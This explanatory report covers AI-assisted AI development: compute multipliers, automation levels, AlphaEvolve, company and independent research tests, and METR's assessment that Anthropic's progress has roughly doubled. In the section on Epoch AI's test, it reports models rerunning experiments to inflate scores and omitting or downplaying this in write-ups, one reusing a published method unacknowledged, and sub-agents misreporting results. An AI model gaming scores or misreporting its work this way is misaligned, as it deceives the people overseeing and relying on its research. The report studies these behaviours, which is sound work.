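# Sudden capability gains from AI-assisted AI development, and how well humans understand the changes

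## What does it mean for AI to help build AI, and what counts as a capability jump?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. For most of the field's history people did all of this work, but that has changed quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code its staff merged into the codebase.

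Observers disagree about what kind of change AI-assisted AI research is. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It describes two views. In the first, AI-assisted research is the beginning of a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, progress speeds up dramatically, and people become less able to understand and control the result. In the second, AI is one more software tool, like the modern programming languages that replaced machine code or the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

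New evidence may not settle the matter, because each side can interpret it to fit its own expectations. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a limit of the technology, while those who expect fast progress see poor tooling that engineers will soon fix.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

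The work starts with data. Staff collect text, code and images, discard what is repetitive or poor, and decide on the mixture. Language models already do much of this sorting. Toner and colleagues report that companies use them at massive scale for judgements that once needed a person, including which documents to keep. Models also write training material, known as synthetic data. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, thinks that better data may explain most of the recent gains in training efficiency. If so, preparing data is one of the most valuable ways for an AI system to contribute.

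The architecture is the network's layout, including how many layers it has, how information passes between them, and how it represents word order. Nearly all current language models use some version of the Transformer, a design from 2017. Researchers usually look for improvements by changing one component, training small models with and without the change, and comparing the results. An AI agent (a model that can run programs and work through many steps without a person prompting each one) can carry out this whole cycle.

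In pretraining, the company feeds the network trillions of words and word fragments, called tokens, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next token more accurately. The average error of those predictions is called the "loss". A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and much of the labour goes into keeping it running. AI systems can rewrite the training code to run faster, watch for faults and diagnose crashes.

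Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes whatever led to high scores more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits that technique with the improvement many users noticed in early 2025. Every task needs an environment (a problem, a workspace and a grader), which is laborious to build by hand. One company employee at the CSET workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments.

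Staff then evaluate the model, although in practice they test it throughout. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. AI systems can write the test questions and grade the answers. The company releases the model last, often after using it internally for some time. The model can therefore be used to develop its successor before the public has access to it.

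Anthropic also distinguishes engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing the next idea), a division that applies across all these stages. At the time of the CSET workshop, AI systems seemed to provide most of their value in engineering, which is why much of the disagreement is about whether they will become similarly useful in research.

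### Training compute, compute multipliers and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A standard estimate is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that achieves the same result with less computing. A 2x multiplier halves the computing needed. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that a 2x multiplier lets a company score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million.

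Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far. Suppose a company used 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train last year's model and triples that to 1.8 × 10²⁵ for this year's. Its researchers have also found a 2x multiplier in data filtering and a 1.5x multiplier in the architecture. If the two improvements do not overlap, they combine to 3x, and effective compute is 5.4 × 10²⁵, nine times last year's.

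Automated AI research mostly improves the methods, since adding chips also requires money, factories and electricity. To double the pace in the example, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If chips still contributed only a factor of three, better methods would have to contribute a factor of 27. That is three years of improvement at the old threefold rate, so the methods would have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra (2026) makes the same point in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and estimates the required increase at about 2.5 to 3 times.

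*LeRoPE* (2026), a study of one change to how a Transformer represents word order, shows the usual way to measure a multiplier. The researchers trained one series of increasingly large models with the old component and another with the new one. They plotted final loss against training compute for both series, then read off how much more compute the old design would need to match the new design's loss. But successive model sizes were at least tenfold apart in compute, and drawing straight lines across such gaps overstates the multiplier.

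A multiplier can change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In that study, the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM, an older network design, was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ operations and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that tests an idea only on small models may therefore badly misjudge how much it would help a large one.

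Effective compute also describes some kinds of progress poorly. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed to train the small model, but it doesn't give the company a model more capable than the large one. Effective compute is a useful way to think about progress, but it can't be measured directly. Ho's best guess is that all software improvements together are worth about 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x.

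### Levels of automation

"AI does the research" can mean many things. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, proposes a scale to distinguish them. O*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, and economists use it to track automation. Its entry for computer scientists is far too coarse for AI R&D, so the three researchers listed more than sixty tasks in AI development and rated each from 0 to 5.

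| Level | What the AI system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1. Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | The same work as before |
| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3. Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
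| 4. Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course, approves outputs |
| 5. Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The ratings apply to tasks, not companies, so in the same team AI might lead on debugging but only assist with choosing a research direction. Denain, Kwon and Ho describe their ratings as quite subjective.

The step from "assists" to "leads" is the important one for human understanding. At level 2 the human reviews everything, while at level 4 the human approves outputs, which a person can do without understanding them. For example, an agent might propose a new mixture of training data, and the researcher in charge might accept it after seeing that benchmark scores went up and finding no harmful side effects. By the terms of the scale, this is properly supervised level 4 work, even if nobody can say why the new mixture is better.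 An unexplained change is one that measurably improves a model although nobody can say why. The scale does not measure how many of these changes there are, and it was not meant to. Full autonomy does not rule out understanding, because an AI system could do a task alone and leave an explanation that people later read and check.

### Jump, acceleration and recursive self-improvement

Discussions of AI progress often run these three together.

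A capability jump is a gain in what models can do that is much larger than the earlier trend would give over the same period. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. To tell them apart, researchers need a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks so that models from different dates can be compared. Suppose a company's models have been gaining 10 points a year on such an index. In a jump, one new model might add 10 extra points before progress returns to its old pace. In an acceleration, the pace might rise to 20 points a year and stay there. Both would produce a total gain of 20 points after one year, so two measurements a year apart could not distinguish them. After two years, the total would be 30 points with the jump and 40 with the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates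 that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, which is a claim about acceleration.

Recursive self-improvement is a process rather than a pattern in the scores. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it as an AI system designing and creating a better one, which creates a better one still, and so on. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and wrote in its 2026 essay that "we are not there yet". Some engineers use it much more loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a 2026 paper on robot skills, notes that the term now covers software agents that improve their prompts and tools while the underlying model stays unchanged.

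The word "self" can also mislead, because no single program has to rewrite its own code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as a whole development system, in which AI can feed most of its gains back into research while people still play a substantial part. But AI doing a growing share of the work is not enough to show that such a loop is running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next, and that a better component does not always make a system better at research.

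In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument gives a reason to expect a loop, but it does not establish that each round brings as much improvement as the last. It also starts from a machine that already surpasses all human researchers, while much of today's dispute concerns systems that do not.

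A jump, an acceleration and a recursive loop can each occur without the other two. A human discovery can produce a jump, and more chips or staff can produce an acceleration. A recursive loop can yield little if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

### Sudden gains and lost understanding

Automated AI research may produce sudden gains in capability, and the people responsible may not understand what caused them. These two claims need separate tests. Toner and colleagues also treat the dangers separately: people have less time to respond when progress is fast, and they are less able to understand and control research when AI does more of it.

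Four models of the future from the CSET workshop show that rapid capability gains and a loss of human understanding can occur together or separately. Both occur in the "explosion" model, where AI systems take over more and more of the work, each round of progress removes the next obstacle, and human understanding falls towards zero as capabilities rise rapidly. In the "expanding pie" model, progress may be very rapid, but it keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make, so they remain central and have at least a fair chance of knowing what they built. In the "fizzle" model, research becomes highly automated but capabilities level off early. A company could then have a codebase and a training recipe that its staff no longer understand, without any dramatic gain in capability. The fourth model is named after Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts nobody has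 sped up limit the speed of the whole. In this model, automation stays partial, the pace remains manageable and people stay closely involved, so neither has to occur.

The two are still likely to influence each other. The workshop participants expected automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can easily follow, and competition to leave less time for reading them. A fast company could slow down to study each change, but it would lose some of the speed it automated its research to gain.

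## What can AI systems already do to improve the models that follow them?

AI systems have already found faster ways to train the models that came after them. Most of the documented successes use a loop in which an AI system proposes a change to some code, runs it, scores the result, keeps the best-scoring version and repeats. Someone has to define in advance what counts as better. When researchers have asked AI systems to work that out for themselves, the results have been much weaker.

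### The propose-and-score loop

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) call it an evolutionary coding agent because it keeps a population of programs and creates new ones from those that do well.

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program (usually a naive one that works) and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
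2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Language models respond with altered versions of the code. The 2025 system used a fast model, Gemini Flash, to cover a wide range of ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, for deeper suggestions.
4. The evaluator runs each version, checks that it is correct and scores it.
5. The best correct versions go into the database, and the cycle returns to step 2.

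A search that always starts from the best program so far can get stuck, because every small change to that program may make it worse even though a very different program would be better. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps a variety of programs in its database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two standard techniques for this. One evolves several separate populations, or "islands", side by side. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

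Google DeepMind applied the loop to the training of Gemini, its family of language models. Training involves multiplying grids of numbers so large that a chip has to process them in pieces. A small, heavily used program called a kernel does this, and its speed depends partly on how it divides the grids. Each way of dividing them is easy to score because a computer can time the kernel. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a way of dividing the grids that made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

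Amdahl's law explains the difference between 23% and 1%. The kernel must have taken up only 4 or 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The 1% saving is equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 1.01x. Anson Ho's best guess for all software progress was 10x a year, which would take about 230 non-overlapping savings of this size. On this evidence, AlphaEvolve did contribute to training its own underlying model, as Novikov and colleagues say, but the contribution was small.

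The saving in labour may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing worldwide for other uses, including research.

People still have to write the evaluator, which can be the hard part. Google DeepMind's staff could set up most of their experiments on open mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, describes many months of effort to find constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. The experts often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing what the system did with their first attempt.

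### What followed AlphaEvolve

By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design TPUs, its own AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the system took two days to find better cache replacement policies (rules for which data a computer keeps in fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. Google Cloud offers the system to other businesses. Klarna, a payments company and early user, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models and also improved the model's quality.

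Other groups soon built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source versions. A fourth, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, so the method does not seem to require anything that only Google has.

Some of the later systems apply the loop to AI research itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, repeatedly edits the training code of a small Transformer and tests each edit against a fixed objective. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps versions according to their scores on coding benchmarks. Parts of its search procedure stay unchanged, however, and people chose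 the benchmarks.

### Anthropic's tests

With every model release, Anthropic tests Claude on a small version of AI-assisted AI development. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3x. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

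Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a speed-up of real training. The figure depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Google's engineers, for example, had already worked on the Gemini code for years, and AlphaEvolve took 1% off the training time. Anthropic considers the comparisons between models, and with the human, more informative than the multiple itself. The human figure comes from a few hours of work, however, and doesn't show how far a person would get in a month. Still, the rise from 3x to 52x on the same task is large and took less than a year.

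A second experiment gave the agents more freedom. The question was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

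share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, recovered 97%.

The agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as much working time, though it cost only about $22 an hour. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. A more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which matter most to AI companies.

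Anthropic's third test measured judgement. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. They showed each model only the work up to that moment and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

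Those moments favour the model, because the human's choice was known to have room for improvement. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the human had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every decision were one of these two kinds, and the best model scored 64% on the first and 20% on the second, it would beat the human overall only if more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions were of the first kind. The test is stronger evidence that models are improving at this kind of judgement than that they already surpass Anthropic's researchers at it.

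### The NanoGPT speed contest

Unlike the tests that Anthropic designed and graded itself, the NanoGPT speedrun is public. Contestants modify a program that trains a small language model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and try to reach a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Each record builds on the previous one, so the contest's history shows who contributed what. An April 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* sorted those contributions into human and AI ones, to see what we can learn from such contests about whether AI is accelerating AI research.

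People made some of the deepest changes. Muon, a new procedure for adjusting the model's parameters during training, cut the contest's best time by 21% in October 2024, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. AI systems began contributing later, and by one count in 2026, they were credited with helping on four recent improvements.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous attempts with 18 models on a version of the contest where the aim is to reach the target loss in fewer training steps. Each attempt could last up to eight days on eight high-end chips. According to the news site Build Fast with AI (2026), Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching the target loss in 2,726 steps. It closed 82% of the gap between the common starting point and a record that dozens of people had built up over months.

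One model working for eight days therefore recovered most of what a community had achieved, but it did not beat the record. Prime Intellect has little confidence that methods from such a contest would scale up or be useful in real training. It ran the experiment because the contest gives rapid feedback, which makes it a convenient test of research ability.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

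In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said it had met the goal. The company defines an intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

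OpenAI set the goal and made the measurements itself, but its published data show heavy use. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This measures running time, so three agent-days do not necessarily produce as much as one day of a person's work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

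Other figures in the same document show that the agents still need human direction. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's task list. Agents wrote more code, monitored more training runs and gave more technical help as the year went on, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output, and people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

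In July 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Post-training covers the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's capabilities and safety does not mention Luna's post-training, so outsiders have little to judge it by. Training a smaller model is also easier than producing a successor that surpasses the model training it.

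### Attempts at whole research projects

Two groups outside the AI companies tried to test the whole research process. Both used questions that human researchers had already answered in papers the AI systems had not seen.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

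Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from outside the scope of the task. After Epoch AI corrected for both, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. Even if a method does nothing, the best of ten runs will typically score about one and a half standard deviations above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised that reruns could inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up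 did not mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way a person has to check everything.

Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

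Kirgis and colleagues chose research questions whose answers can't be graded with a single score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked how to detect changes in the data given to a model built for tables. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time to write a conference-quality paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

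The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, debugged rented machines that kept crashing, and surveyed the literature well enough to impress the reviewers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted how the runs might fail had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but this did not happen. The agents' initial hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the original authors' first ideas.

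The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, using small or artificial datasets, and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours. It concluded that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents asked AI reviewers for feedback many times. The reviewing agent they were told to consult never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

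This study calls for caution because it covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had none worth submitting. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures, and the reviewers mainly criticized the choice of experiments, which more computing power would not have fixed.

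The two studies differ on how honestly the agents reported their work. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better conclusion. Agents working under the main agent did misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Epoch AI's test included a number that agents could inflate, which may explain part of the difference.

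### Fixed scores and open questions

AlphaEvolve, the code-speed test, the supervision project and the NanoGPT contest all began with a person deciding what to measure. The AI system could then try many ideas and use the scores to pick the best. It did not need good judgement about any single idea, since a bad one wasted only the time spent testing it. By contrast, the agents in the Kirgis study had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was convincing, whether a failed hypothesis deserved a better test and whether the paper was good enough, and they got those decisions wrong.

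Epoch AI's test fits this division less neatly, because it did supply metrics and a baseline. Fable 5 failed that test with 3,000 hours of chip time, yet came first in Prime Intellect's contest with at most about 1,500. The likeliest explanation is that small adjustments can add up to a win in the contest, while Epoch AI asked for one new technique and discounted gains from anything else. The contest's past solutions are also public, so Fable 5 may have trained on some of them. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which makes its failures harder to interpret. A fixed score helps most when small changes can improve it and the feedback is reliable.

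Even a reliable score can leave out things people care about. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR found in March 2026 that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions from recent agents.

The boundary between the two kinds of work could move. In the Kirgis study, AI reviewers identified many of the faults that AI authors could not repair. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts as the score in reinforcement learning and train models on open questions too. The study can't show whether reviewers have this ability, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The models are also changing. Both studies mainly tested models from mid-2026, and *AI R&D-relevant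 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

How much these weaknesses hold back AI development depends on what kind of work it mostly involves. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, agents can already do much of the work that advances the frontier, and poor judgement about open questions would slow them less than the two rejected papers suggest. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this is possible, but they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a well-specified score.

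## Has AI assistance already made capabilities grow faster?

If AI agents already do much of the work that advances the frontier, the companies that use them most should now be improving their models faster than before. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 investigating whether this is happening. In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speed-up. The evidence for the speed-up is fairly strong, but the evidence that AI caused it is weaker, partly because Anthropic kept much of that evidence out of the published version.

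### METR's access to Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team mostly used to analyse the data.

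Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR did see their benchmark scores and the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. This internal date is closer than a public release date to when the company had the capability, because a public release depends partly on when the company chooses to launch. Internal dates also exist for models that Anthropic never released.

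### How a slope on an index becomes a speed

METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Such an index has to put models on one scale even though they took different tests, some easy and some hard. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the usual calculation for a mathematics index that its researchers scaled to be comparable with the ECI. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model answers correctly is

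P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 1, a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the recorded answers. Since easy and hard questions share one scale, a model's index score can keep rising after the model has nearly reached 100% on an old benchmark.

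If the scores of a company's models rise along a straight line, they gain the same number of points each year. Suppose they gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards. The ratio of the slopes is 1.9, so the company now makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in 1.9 years. The ratio is the same whether the index runs from 0 to 1 or from 100 to 200, because the units cancel out.

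The estimated acceleration depends on how the scale spaces tasks by difficulty. Recent models are the ones that solve the hardest tasks, so the true acceleration is larger if those tasks are further above the rest than the index places them, and smaller if they are closer. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate changed a lot.

| What METR estimated | Times the earlier rate |
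|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI growth under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, from all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval is too narrow for most purposes because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. Most alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about as well as METR's. So on the benchmark evidence alone, progress may have become nearly three times as fast or hardly faster at all. METR's judgement of "about twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish, and at least one team member disagreed with that judgement.

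A second uncertainty is whether the change is an acceleration or a single jump. Scores from Anthropic's newer internal models make a single jump hard to defend because they continue the steeper line, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was one big step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The steeper line still covers only a year, which is a short time for judging whether a change will last.

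### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment without METR's consent. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning the growth in compute multipliers, are probably the most important for working out the cause. Without them, a reader can't check how much faster Anthropic's methods are improving, or METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit and for expecting the acceleration to continue or stop.

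Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a post quoted by Brinsa that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a working compute multiplier is valuable to any competitor, but it also means that companies are least likely to publish the most useful evidence about acceleration. Even full disclosure might not have settled the argument, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it.

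METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

### Causes other than AI assistance

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, a simple reading is that without AI it would now be 1.2 times the old pace. METR also thinks that other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

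More training compute is the most obvious alternative explanation. A company that suddenly trained much larger models would see its scores rise faster even if nobody's work had changed. METR saw the internal figures and is confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

That leaves the computing that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips to test them on. The argument uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

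(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI makes the researchers K times as productive and the company also multiplies their experiment compute by K, progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI directly contributes 55% of that gain and the added compute contributes the rest. If the two together make up METR's 80%, AI's own share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from purchase records. Chips for experiments also have to be diverted from other uses, such as the next training run or the service that customers pay for. If diverting them would disrupt those uses too much, the company will add fewer chips and AI's share of the gain will be higher. If Anthropic moved the chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, AI is a cause of the whole gain, even though the gain also required the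 chips.

A change of technique could also have raised the pace, as happened recently with reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and work through a problem in writing before they answer. To see whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI's researchers took four measures of capability and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They tested each curve by fitting it to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the capabilities of later models. On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, with one line for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep.

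The arrival of reasoning models cannot easily explain METR's result, because METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025 and already includes much of their effect. It is still an important precedent, because this change of technique made progress two or three times as fast when AI was writing very little of the code, at least at Anthropic. 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay in which Anthropic described its use of AI, gives Claude's share of the company's merged code as single digits before February 2025. Another such change in late 2025 would look much the same on the AECI, and a reader without the redacted material can't exclude it.

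Benchmark scores can also rise because a company trains its models on material that resembles the tests. If the company had always done this to the same degree, every score would be inflated by a similar amount and the slope would hardly change, so this could explain an acceleration only if Anthropic started tuning harder in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to trust the Anthropic-only figure more.

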